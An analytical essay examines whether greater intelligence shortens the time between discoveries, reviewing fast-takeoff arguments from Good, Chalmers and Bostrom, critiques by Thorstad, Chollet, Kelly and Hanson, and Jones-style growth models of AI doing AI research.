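# Does greater intelligence shorten the time between discoveries? The evidence behind fast-takeoff arguments

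## The argument from greater intelligence to faster discovery

A fast takeoff is a passage from AI systems of roughly human ability to systems far beyond it within days, months or at most a few years. Writers who expect one usually argue that AI research is intellectual work, so machines that surpass people at intellectual work will also be better at AI research. Their results will make the next machines more capable, and those machines will find the next results sooner. Recursive self-improvement is the general name for AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next ones. If each round also speeds up the next, the process is called an intelligence explosion. Critics reply that the argument simply assumes the next results will come sooner. Greater intelligence might keep producing discoveries but no faster than before, because the remaining discoveries are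 harder.

A discovery here means a new result or method that advances a field. In AI research, it means an improvement that makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to run. The time between discoveries is the calendar time from one discovery to the next of comparable size. The sizes must be comparable because counting smaller discoveries would shorten the gaps even if research had not sped up.

### Good, Chalmers and Bostrom

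The argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and declined to guess what principles they would use.

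Good's passage contains no rates. If a machine can design a better machine, a better one is possible, but it won't necessarily take less time to arrive than its predecessor did.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) made the argument's premises explicit. He supposes that a system more intelligent than any human builds a successor, which builds another, each more intelligent than its maker by at least a fixed margin. Enough of these steps lead to superintelligence, which he places at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The sequence depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

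The argument depends heavily on this thesis. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than its maker, then after forty-nine generations the system is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. Chalmers also describes a way for the thesis to fail, in which a 10% gain yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would then never exceed about 21%, however many generations followed. Chalmers points out that the thesis only has to hold for some class of systems, and for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. He defends it by comparing what Alan Turing could design with what an average person could. The comparison suggests that small differences in ability can produce large differences in design, but it doesn't show whether each further design is harder than the last.

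Chalmers's formal conclusion also gives no date. To add "soon", he uses a separate premise, that systems beyond human level will run on hardware much faster than the human brain. By "soon" he means within decades, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable. So in his version, the pace comes mostly from fast hardware, and greater intelligence explains the level that successive systems reach.

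Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, dealt with pace directly. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives his formula:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the effort that people or machines apply to making a system smarter. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists, that is, how hard it is to make it smarter by applying effort. Progress is quick when skilled effort is plentiful, when improvements come easily, or both. Bostrom expects effort to grow after AI reaches human level, at first because success attracts money and people. Later comes a point he calls the crossover, beyond which most of the improvement to the system is the system's own work. From there any gain in ability feeds back into the effort behind the next gain. He concludes that a takeoff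 lasting anywhere from minutes to years looks likely, without excluding a slow one over decades or longer. (Bostrom reserves "fast" for minutes to days and calls months to years "moderate"; the usual looser sense of fast takeoff takes in both.)

An example in the reading-group guide shows how weak the feedback can be before the crossover. Suppose that Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and that its own staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The improvement saves 0.05% of their time, so their next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. This is feedback, but it is too weak for anyone to notice. A 10% improvement can speed up the next one by close to 10% only if the product does nearly all the work of improving itself.

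The guide sets out Bostrom's case in ten numbered steps and concludes that it is unconvincing. The step that bears directly on the time between discoveries is the claim that recalcitrance will not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence. This claim plays the same role in Bostrom's argument as the proportionality thesis does in Chalmers's. The philosopher David Thorstad attacks both arguments in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

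### Three claims inside one assumption

I. J. Good, David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom all assume that more intelligence brings the next discovery sooner. This assumption combines three claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others.

The least controversial claim is that a smarter searcher solves a problem of fixed difficulty sooner (the solving claim). *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind on the work behind achievements, uses the example of chess, where a novice may have to calculate at length to understand the same position that an expert understands almost at once.

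Once somebody has found an improvement, the next person has to find a different one, which will be harder if researchers tend to make the easy improvements early. Each further step of progress then takes more research effort than the last, which economists call diminishing returns to research. A fast takeoff therefore requires that ability rise faster than the difficulty of the next problem. In his newsletter Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith reduced the 2026 debate over an intelligence explosion to this race between ideas becoming harder to find and AI becoming better at finding them.

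The argument also depends on the supply claim, that worthwhile discoveries do not run out. The race claim could hold in a field for twenty discoveries in a row, and then there could be none left to make. For example, no method that sorts a list purely by comparing its items can use fewer than a known minimum number of comparisons, however clever its designer, and some larger part of AI research could have a similar limit. A fast takeoff needs only enough discoveries to reach far superhuman ability.

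Chalmers lists ways the proportionality thesis might fail, and they match these claims fairly closely. More intelligent systems might not be better designers, which would refute the solving claim. Returns might diminish, as in his sequence of 10%, 5% and 2.5%, which would undermine the race claim. Or intelligence might have an upper limit, where the supply of improvements would end.

### Difficulty divided by rate

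A simple relation keeps the claims apart:

$$\text{time to the next discovery} = \frac{\text{difficulty of the discovery}}{\text{rate of research}}$$

Difficulty can be counted in researcher-years, each a year of work by one researcher of today's ability. The rate of research is the number of researcher-years a field completes in one calendar year. A researcher who does in a year what takes today's researcher three years counts as three. The time a discovery takes is its difficulty divided by the rate of research. For a step of fixed size, this is the inverse of Bostrom's ratio, with difficulty in place of recalcitrance and the rate of research in place of optimisation power.

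In a hypothetical field, the next discovery takes 100 researcher-years of work and the field does 100 researcher-years of work annually, so the gap is twelve months. Each discovery then raises the rate of research by 30%. If the work required rises by 20% per discovery, each gap is 1.2/1.3 of the one before, or about 8% shorter. If it rises by 50%, the factor is 1.5/1.3 and each gap is about 15% longer.

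| Steps taken | Rate of research (researcher-years per year) | Difficulty, rising 20% a step (researcher-years) | Gap (months) | Difficulty, rising 50% a step (researcher-years) | Gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 12.0 | 100 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 130 | 120 | 11.1 | 150 | 13.8 |
| 5 | 371 | 249 | 8.0 | 759 | 24.5 |
| 10 | 1,379 | 619 | 5.4 | 5,767 | 50.2 |

In both cases, the field gets faster at solving a given problem. After ten steps, it could solve its original problem, which first took a year, in under four weeks. But the wait for the next discovery has fallen by more than half in one case and grown to over four years in the other. Evidence that an AI system solves set problems much faster than its predecessor is therefore evidence about the rate of research. Predicting the time between discoveries also requires an estimate of how difficult the next problems are.

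Shrinking gaps do not guarantee a fast takeoff either. In the favourable case, the first ten discoveries take about seven years. If the starting gap is one month instead of twelve, they take about seven months. The length of a takeoff therefore also depends on the starting gap and on how many discoveries separate human-level from far superhuman AI. The percentages here are set by hand, whereas growth equations calculate the rate of research from the progress already made.

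Chalmers quotes a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who, as Chalmers notes, later stopped endorsing its argument. Yudkowsky reasoned that computing speed doubles every two years of work, so once AI systems do the work, the first doubling takes two years. The systems then run twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three months, so infinitely many doublings fit within four years. This result depends on every doubling taking the same two years of work in the machines' subjective time. If the work required doubles each time, the gap between doublings stays at two years. If it triples, the gaps grow from two years to three, then to four and a half.

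Whether discoveries are coming faster depends partly on what counts as a comparable step. Chalmers concedes that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, such as a logarithmic one. If a system's score doubles every year, the time between doublings stays constant, but the time between successive hundred-point gains shrinks towards zero. A claim that discoveries are coming faster requires a measure on which equal steps mean roughly equal gains in something people care about.

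### Effort is not calendar time

In the favourable case of the table, a discovery after ten steps takes about six times as much work as the original one, yet it arrives in less than half the time. People on opposite sides of the debate can therefore both be right about their data. Economists usually measure research effort, the amount of work that goes into research, by the number of researchers or by spending adjusted for wages. Research productivity is progress per unit of that effort. When productivity falls, each discovery takes more effort, but whether it also takes more time depends on how fast the total effort grows.

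Sunehag makes this point about AI. Better systems can help produce code and training tasks faster, which leaves more resources for building the next system. Progress can therefore accelerate in calendar time even as comparable improvements need more total work. He cites GitHub, the code-hosting site, which reported 7.38 billion commits (saved changes to code) in September 2026, more than five times the number a year earlier. Commits measure activity, and nobody knows how many of these contributed to a discovery.

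It also matters whether one counts human or machine effort, because each improvement may take more computation but fewer human hours. If human hours were what limited research, the time between improvements then falls too. A mathematical result from September 2026, which Sunehag discusses for other reasons, gives a sense of how much machine work can go into one discovery. OpenAI reported that roughly 10,000 AI agents had worked for 88 hours to prove that a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. If every agent ran throughout, that is about 100 years of agent time in less than four days.

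Sunehag therefore sets a stricter test for recursive self-improvement than the phrase usually implies. Successive systems must be able to make comparable further improvements with less work. An AI company whose discoveries came faster only because it used more computation on each would fail this test, though it might still be heading for a fast takeoff.

### Speed, number and quality

An AI system can raise the rate of research by thinking faster, by running as more copies, or by thinking better. Only thinking better is greater intelligence in the strict sense. Chalmers says that an increase in speed alone does not count as an increase in intelligence, and he treats explosions in speed, in the number of artificial researchers and in intelligence as separate developments that may or may not occur together.

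Speed is the easiest to quantify. Noahpinion quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who estimates that today's AI systems work at about 10 times human speed. Since an automated researcher would also work nights and weekends, Patel estimates that each would do roughly 50 times as much in a week as a human researcher. (Working at ten times the speed for 168 hours a week instead of 40 gives a factor of 42, close to his estimate.) But faster thinking does not speed up every part of research. Suppose that a discovery takes twelve months, six spent thinking and six waiting for experiments to run. Thinking ten times as fast cuts the total to 6.6 months, which less than doubles the rate of discovery. An input that more thinking cannot replace, such as computing power or experiments, is called a bottleneck.

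More copies face the same bottlenecks. Researchers working at the same time also duplicate some of each other's work, so twice as many of them produce less than twice the progress. Some work also has to happen in order, since nobody can test an idea before somebody has had it.

Better thinking might help where faster thinking and more researchers do not. A researcher with better judgement can settle a question with fewer experiments, which makes the experimental bottleneck less severe. She may also see an approach that a thousand weaker colleagues would never have tried. How much better machines would think is harder to predict than how much faster they would work. Good himself thought that machines had the advantage in speed and accuracy at routine calculation, and that people had the advantage in imagination.

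A takeoff could in principle come mostly from running systems faster and running more of them. Chalmers allows that even if gains in intelligence tail off, a limited gain combined with a large increase in speed would produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. This helps the case for fast takeoff but makes the evidence harder to interpret. If a company runs ten times as many copies of a somewhat smarter system and its time between discoveries halves, no one can tell from the halving alone how much of it is due to the extra intelligence.

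## Philosophical objections: is intelligence an unlimited source of new ideas?

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* (2011), a contributor to LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI, complained that people who fear an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a "cornucopia" of novelty. The contributor said they assume without argument that "if you increase intelligence you also decrease the distance between discoveries", and compared intelligence to a searchlight. A brighter light reaches further, but each new discovery may also lie further away than the last. An explosion therefore requires the light's reach to grow faster than the distances, which is the race claim in other words.

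The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) listed five assumptions behind the expectation that superhuman AI will arrive soon, including that intelligence can expand without limit, and found no evidence for any of them. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Bostrom's arguments for a fast takeoff "fundamentally circular".

An argument is circular if the only support for one of its premises is the conclusion. If a writer states a premise openly but gives a poor reason for it, the argument is weak, and better evidence could repair it. Most of the writers accused of circularity have weak arguments rather than circular ones.

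### Who assumes it and who argues for it

The charge applies best to Good, who gave no reason why later designs should come sooner. It also applies to Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, which simply assumed that each doubling of computing speed takes the same amount of work.

By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer took this for granted and treated the rate as something to investigate. His paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identified the key issue as the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional mental work a system gets by using its mental work to make better or faster minds. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel take a list of possible bottlenecks from the researcher Anders Sandberg and explain why they think each is unlikely to matter much. But ruling out bottlenecks shows only that an explosion could happen, and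 doesn't establish its rate.

Chalmers states the proportionality thesis as a premise and defends it with one comparison. Bostrom gives several reasons to expect improvements to stay easy. David Thorstad examines both arguments at length.

### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, though many sceptics dispute both claims. He objects only to the assumptions about growth. On his definition, the singularity hypothesis requires the intelligence of self-improving systems to grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Ordinary exponential growth may be too slow for this. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even at one doubling every two years it takes twenty. Most defenders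 therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. In Bostrom's model, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

Growth like this would also have to last. A famous model from 1960 projected that world population would grow hyperbolically and become infinite by 2026. The projections Thorstad cites now show it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

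His first reason for doubt is that growth this fast is so unusual that it deserves a low probability until somebody produces strong evidence for it. How low depends on what it is compared with. Sustained hyperbolic growth looks extraordinary next to the history of any one technology, but less so to someone who believes that the world economy has accelerated over the long run.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish go first, and the waits between catches grow longer. He allows that AI researchers would cope better with the mass of existing knowledge, which slows human researchers down. But he calls fishing-out "a feature of problems, not agents", so replacing the researchers does not remove it. He is right that the remaining problems are harder, though how fast AI researchers would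 solve them is a separate question.

Bottlenecks are another worry. If engineers cannot speed up one-tenth of a process, the whole process can get at most ten times faster. Hardware faces constraints too, since the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, the chips' energy demands are growing, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These are good reasons to expect some slowing, particularly in hardware. But better programs could still bring gains even if transistors can't shrink further, though how much is unknown.

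Thorstad's remaining reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites research in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks. The chess result depends partly on the rating scale, which is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in those odds.

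### His objections to Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad calls Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person the observational argument, and notes that it rests on a single observation. Chalmers's argument requires proportionate gains over many generations of machines, and Turing's case shows at most that one such gain occurred. The example is also favourable to Chalmers, because it comes from the first years of computing, before researchers had made the easy discoveries.

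Thorstad adds that the comparison switches from intelligence to skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers. If Chalmers restated the comparison in terms of design ability, he would have to show that Turing's machines could themselves design something, and that Turing's design ability was only slightly above average, which seems false. These objections succeed, and they leave the proportionality thesis with almost no evidence behind it.

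Thorstad finds five suggestions in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for why recalcitrance might stay low. He accepts three as plausible descriptions of progress: engineers might streamline the first computer emulation of a human brain, give a system more to read, or run it on more hardware. But nothing in these scenarios shows that the gains would continue until superintelligence. Thorstad thinks the other two only restate the hope behind the hypothesis. They are that a single software insight might produce superintelligence in one leap, and that a system might become good enough at general reasoning to improve itself rapidly. Either could happen, but Bostrom gives no evidence that either is likely.

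*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* goes through an overlapping list of arguments and finds a hidden assumption of speed in each. Bostrom imagines an AI system held back by one weak component, which leaps ahead once that component passes a threshold. The leap is quick only if the weak component improves quickly. He also suggests that the gap between a dull person and Einstein may be tiny on the full scale of possible minds. The critique answers that a short distance does not imply a short time. A commenter reasonably replied that distance and time should at least correlate, so the argument carries some weight. The critique's most useful reply is to Bostrom's point about fast reading. An AI system might absorb a library in hours, but the relevant time is how long it takes to get from one version of the system to the next, more capable one.

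*Superintelligence 6* contains an objection to Bostrom that does not depend on circularity. Developers use every source of improvement they can find on the way to human level. Extra reading and hardware would greatly improve an AI system that reached that level without having used them, but a system that can read very fast will probably have read most of the internet while it was still fairly stupid.

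Bostrom's one quantitative argument starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He supposes that a system's capacity, $I$, doubles every 18 months through hardware and software progress, while people apply roughly constant effort. Each month's gain is then proportional to $I$. Since the gain equals effort divided by recalcitrance, recalcitrance must be falling as $1/I$. Once the system supplies the effort itself, in proportion to its own capacity, the two effects multiply:

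$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\text{effort}}{\text{recalcitrance}} \propto \frac{I}{1/I} = I^2$$

This is hyperbolic growth. Thorstad objects that research effort was never constant. He cites economists' estimate that the effort needed for each doubling of chip capacity rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and concludes that recalcitrance was rising.

That conclusion mixes two measures. Effort per doubling rose eighteenfold, but Bostrom's recalcitrance is effort per unit of capacity, and a doubling in 2014 added far more units than a doubling in 1971. At one doubling every two years, capacity grew about three-million-fold over the period, so effort per unit fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Putting this into Bostrom's formula changes the growth from $I^2$ to about $I^{1.8}$, which is still hyperbolic. Thorstad's correction defeats the argument only if, as he claims, intelligence grows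 much more slowly than hardware. If every doubling of hardware adds a fixed amount of intelligence, then recalcitrance did rise eighteenfold. So the dispute is mostly about how hardware translates into intelligence, and much less about whether chip research got harder.

### Research capacity can outgrow difficulty

The same figures show why diminishing returns do not by themselves rule out a fast takeoff. An eighteenfold rise in research effort over some 21 doublings means each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before. Thorstad warns that even a small decline in productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles, but research capacity can compound too.

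Suppose that AI systems did all the research on chips, and that doubling chip capacity doubled the number of AI researchers, each as productive as before. Each doubling would then need 14% more work than the last but have twice as many researchers to do it, so it would take 57% (1.14/2) as long. If the first doubling took 24 months, the next three would take about 14, 8 and 4.5 months. In this example, the time between doublings would shrink unless each one took at least twice as much work as the last.

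The example is generous because it ignores duplication between researchers and the years it takes to build a chip factory. It relies on growth in the number of researchers, not in their intelligence, and extrapolates from past progress in chips, though physical limits may slow future progress. Even so, it shows that an argument from rising difficulty alone is incomplete. Thorstad's own paper notes that several models of explosive growth already include diminishing research productivity. Strictly hyperbolic growth is more doubtful. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds it harder to achieve than recent models based on economics suggest, but identifies slower forms of growth that are still faster than exponential.

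None of this refutes Thorstad, who treats diminishing returns as one reason for doubt among several and asks for a strong argument on the other side. The 2022 working-paper version of *Against the singularity hypothesis* called the growth assumptions "implausible", while the published version calls them "undersupported". The milder word fits his evidence better, since neither he nor Chalmers and Bostrom have shown whether the time between discoveries would shrink.

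### A ceiling on intelligence

Some critics go further and argue that greater intelligence would stop producing new ideas. One reason is that intelligence may have a maximum, and people may already be close to it. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, has defended two versions of this view.

In a 2017 essay quoted in Mind Matters (2018), Chollet observed that none of the billions of human brains has designed an intelligence greater than itself. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* lists some of the essay's other points: intelligence is always specific to a situation, most human intelligence is in civilisation and not in the brain, and the present bottleneck is our environment.

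The observation about single brains is weak evidence, because no single brain has designed an airliner from scratch either. Teams do this kind of work with inherited knowledge and tools, as Chollet's own emphasis on civilisation implies, and a company could run its AI systems as a very large team. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) makes a related distinction between an individual's intelligence and "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with the help of technology. If human progress came mostly from techne, smarter individuals may matter less than Good supposed, although AI systems could also build and share tools.

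Another reply to Chollet's essay concerns the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems, including problems in purely random worlds. *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, contains the sensible answer that a superintelligent machine only has to outperform people in this universe.

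In March 2026 posts that Noahpinion quotes, Chollet described intelligence more precisely, as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He had earlier defined it as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it has. That efficiency can have a maximum because a given amount of experience contains only so much information. Chollet compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, where further work makes little difference once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere.

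This could be correct and still leave a lot of room for improvement. A learner at 80% of the maximum efficiency can improve by only a quarter, but one at 1% can improve a hundredfold. Chollet believes that smart people fall somewhat short of the maximum, but nobody has measured by how much. Kelly's objection to unlimited intelligence has the same problem, because a fast takeoff requires only that the limit be far above human level.

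Noah Smith is sympathetic to Chollet's view. He suggests that people may already be near the theoretical maximum at a few things, such as drawing conclusions from sparse data. Smith writes that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like a fairly smart normal person when discussing where to get lunch. Perhaps there is not much room to be better at choosing lunch. AI research, however, is more like mathematics and coding, where Smith agrees that machines have improved quickly.

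Small gains near a ceiling can also have large effects. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a mathematician gets each step right 99% of the time. She completes the proof without a mistake in about 37% of attempts. If she gets each step right 99.9% of the time, she succeeds in about 90%. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern similarly objects that critics overlook the nonlinear returns to small advantages in intelligence.

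He was answering a different argument for a ceiling, which a commenter on *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* had drawn from the theory of computation and applied to self-improvement. Designing circuits and managing memory involve versions of the travelling salesman problem and similar puzzles. Every known method that always finds the best solution can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. If no fast method exists, as most computer scientists believe, doubling the computing power may allow only slightly larger puzzles to be solved. The commenter also noted that the cases that come up in practice may be much easier than the worst ones, and that a designer who wants a better chip doesn't need the best possible chip.

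Finally, speed could partly make up for a ceiling on intelligence, as Chalmers allows. Chollet accepts that machines will have advantages in speed and memory, but thinks people can get most of these from external tools. A notebook does extend a person's memory, but no tool lets her do ten years of thinking in one year. Smith, who takes the ceiling seriously, still expects large gains in productivity because companies can add AI workers by building data centres, whereas the number of human minds depends on the birth rate.

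### Irreducible error

In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many important tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning that some error remains however good the reasoning is, because the outcome is partly random. They think that trained people are already close to that limit in many areas, and that chess, where machines far surpass us, is unusual. They predict that AI systems will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, especially if the people work in teams with simple tools.

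Smith connects this to chaos. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring the present grows exponentially over time. If the error doubled every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about twenty days, because ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand. Greater intelligence would not improve the forecast once the forecaster had used all the information in the measurements.

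This is convincing as an account of prediction, but unpredictability is less of a problem for discovery, because researchers have some choice about which questions to pursue and can often avoid the unpredictable ones. An engineer can design a roof that keeps out the rain without knowing when it will rain. In AI research, the result of a single experiment may be partly luck, but researchers can repeat the experiment and average the results. This takes more computing power and time, but they can still find the answer.

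The error is also irreducible only for a particular set of data. A new blood test can let doctors predict a disease that even a brilliant doctor could not have predicted from the symptoms. Inventing the test is a discovery, and greater intelligence might bring it sooner. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a reason to think that some fields have much less to gain from intelligence than others, so success at mathematics is a poor guide to what AI systems could do in politics.

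### Contact with the world

Kelly's older objection, in The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008), is that thinking does not produce facts. He called the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". He argued that no mind could work out how cells age by reading and thinking about all the existing literature. Someone has to do the experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years because cellular processes cannot be rushed. He also argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

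Kelly repeats the argument in The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, where he adds that imaginative, persistent people often succeed in science when the cleverest don't. Clifford Sosin made a similar case in 2026. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, he writes that we have "a thin scatter of facts about the world" and that reasoning fills the space between them. In coding and mathematics, that space is smooth and the answers are easy to check, so a better reasoner does very well. He thinks most of what matters depends on complex systems, where a better reasoner can't supply the missing facts.

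*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* dismisses computer simulation as a substitute for experiments on most physical and social systems, because simulating them accurately would take far too much computation. Kelly expects simulations of cells and atoms, but notes that somebody would have to check them against real cells and atoms, and that these checks could go only as fast as the real processes.

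These writers are right that experiments set a minimum time for many discoveries. But the number of experiments a discovery needs depends partly on who chooses them. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 possible explanations, exactly one of which is true. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 experiments on average. If she can design experiments that each rule out half of the remaining explanations, she needs only ten. If each experiment takes a month, this shortens the search from roughly forty years to ten months.

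Even in this example, no amount of intelligence can reliably get a researcher below ten experiments, because an experiment with two possible outcomes cannot be relied on to do better than halve the possibilities. Smarter scientists will gain little if scientists already choose their experiments nearly as well as possible, but they could gain a lot if most experiments today are closer to testing one explanation at a time. Which is closer to the truth presumably varies by field, and Kelly's examples don't settle it.

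Existing data may also contain discoveries that nobody has made yet. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses by analyzing observations that Tycho Brahe had already spent decades recording. Pure mathematics depends even less on observation. Noahpinion reports that an AI model recently disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years, and the result required no new experimental data.

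AI research depends on slow experiments more than mathematics does, but less than cell biology. Its experiments run on computers, so they don't have to wait for cells to grow, but large ones need many chips and can take a long time. Kelly's argument therefore applies less strongly to AI research than to curing cancer. He also has no doubt that a superhuman AI would accelerate science, and he hopes the rate of discovery will rise significantly, but he rejects the idea of instant results. Most of what he wrote is compatible with a takeoff over several years.

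### A few general abilities or many particular ones?

Even if greater intelligence shortens the time between discoveries in one field, it might not do so in others. In a 2026 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson asks whether intelligence consists of a few general abilities or of a large stock of particular ones. He has been thinking about this since he first studied AI in 1984, and describes it as a key point of disagreement in his early exchanges with Yudkowsky. (Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the speed of AI self-improvement online in 2008.)

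Hanson argues that people who learn mathematics easily can usually learn other hard things too, so a country might do well by giving its most important jobs to its best mathematics students. But a country that trained its people mainly in mathematics and sold mathematical advice to the world would not get rich, because demand is small and little of the skill carries over to other work. An AI system with superhuman mathematics might be able to learn almost anything, like the gifted student, or it might just have a great deal of one skill, like the country.

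If intelligence is a few general abilities, above all the ability to learn, a system that improved these abilities would learn every subject faster. Its gains in AI research would soon shorten the time between discoveries in chemistry or medicine too, at least where experiments were not the main delay. If intelligence is a large collection of specialized methods, someone would have to develop AI separately for each field. Discoveries might then come very fast in coding and mathematics but hardly any faster elsewhere.

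Hanson thinks the second picture is more likely. In his view, smarter people mostly have better brain hardware, which lets them apply humanity's shared stock of particular methods faster and more reliably. He thinks even an explosion in AI systems' mathematical and coding abilities would take decades to spread through the economy, because the systems would not learn most other tasks much faster than before. He argues that they are further ahead in mathematics and coding because answers there are easy to check. Training can automatically reward a correct proof, but nobody can check a business strategy in the same way.

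A version of fast takeoff is still possible. AI research consists largely of coding, mathematics and experiments on computers, so self-improvement might accelerate there even if the skills did not transfer to other fields. The resulting systems would be far superhuman at building AI and perhaps ordinary at much else. Reed (2026) likewise argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence across all fields. But progress in AI research may eventually require abilities outside coding and mathematics, such as judging which lines of work deserve years of effort. A lack of transfer would then slow self-improvement too.

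As evidence for his bet, Hanson notes that AI has gained little traction in most jobs outside mathematics and coding, and that the total wages of programmers have not noticeably risen, as he would expect if AI had made them much more productive. Readers of the blog replied that it is too soon to judge. One wrote that hardly any of the firms involved have been through an annual review or a hiring plan since coding agents became useful. Another said that if someone used AI to make a software library run three times as fast, colleagues might still reject the new version in code review, because they would have to understand and trust it first. One would therefore expect slow economic effects if AI skills transferred poorly, but also if they transferred well and institutions adapted slowly. A more direct test would train a system heavily in mathematics and measure how much less practice it then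 needed to learn an unrelated subject.

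## Mathematical models of when the time between discoveries shrinks

Gaps between discoveries shrink if research capacity grows faster than the difficulty of the next discovery. Economists have an equation that relates the two, and most recent models of an intelligence explosion start from it. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed it to repair earlier growth models, which predicted that an economy with more researchers would keep growing faster. He argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this prediction. In his version, new ideas become harder to find as technology advances:

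$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

$A$ is the level of technology, and $dA/dt$ is how fast it rises. $L$ is the number of researchers, and $\delta$ (delta) is a constant that sets their productivity. The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. At $\lambda = 1$, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, while at $\lambda = 0.6$ they make only about 1.5 times as much. The exponent $\beta$ (beta) accounts for diminishing returns. At $\beta = 0$, a team of constant size doubles the technology at regular intervals. At any higher value, each doubling takes the team $2^{\beta}$ times as long as the last, or 41% longer at $\beta = 0.5$.

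Here, each doubling of $A$ counts as one discovery. Doublings come at regular intervals only if the research workforce grows enough to offset the rising difficulty. The workforce must multiply by $2^{\beta/\lambda}$ each time technology doubles, which is about 1.8 when $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$. Technology then grows $\lambda/\beta$ times as fast as the workforce. Long-run growth in Jones's model therefore depends on population growth, which supplies the extra researchers.

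### Putting AI researchers into the equation

When people do the research, better technology speeds up further research only a little, as in the example of Google's search engine. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky guesses that if Intel's engineers had much older computers, the doubling time of Moore's law would rise from 18 months to something like 19, and that with much newer ones it would fall to something like 17. Better chips raise $A$ in Jones's equation, but $L$, the number of people, stays the same.

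The feedback becomes strong when the technology supplies the researchers. Suppose that AI systems do all AI research on a fixed set of chips with computing power $C$. Let $A$ now stand for the efficiency of their software, meaning the amount of research work it gets out of each unit of computing power. The workforce is then $L = C \times A$, so doubling the efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

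$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta (CA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate, $\delta C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, the growth rate rises along with $A$. Each doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before, and this factor is below 1. The gaps therefore shrink exactly when

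$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1$$

At $r = 1$ the doublings come at regular intervals, and below 1 the gaps lengthen.

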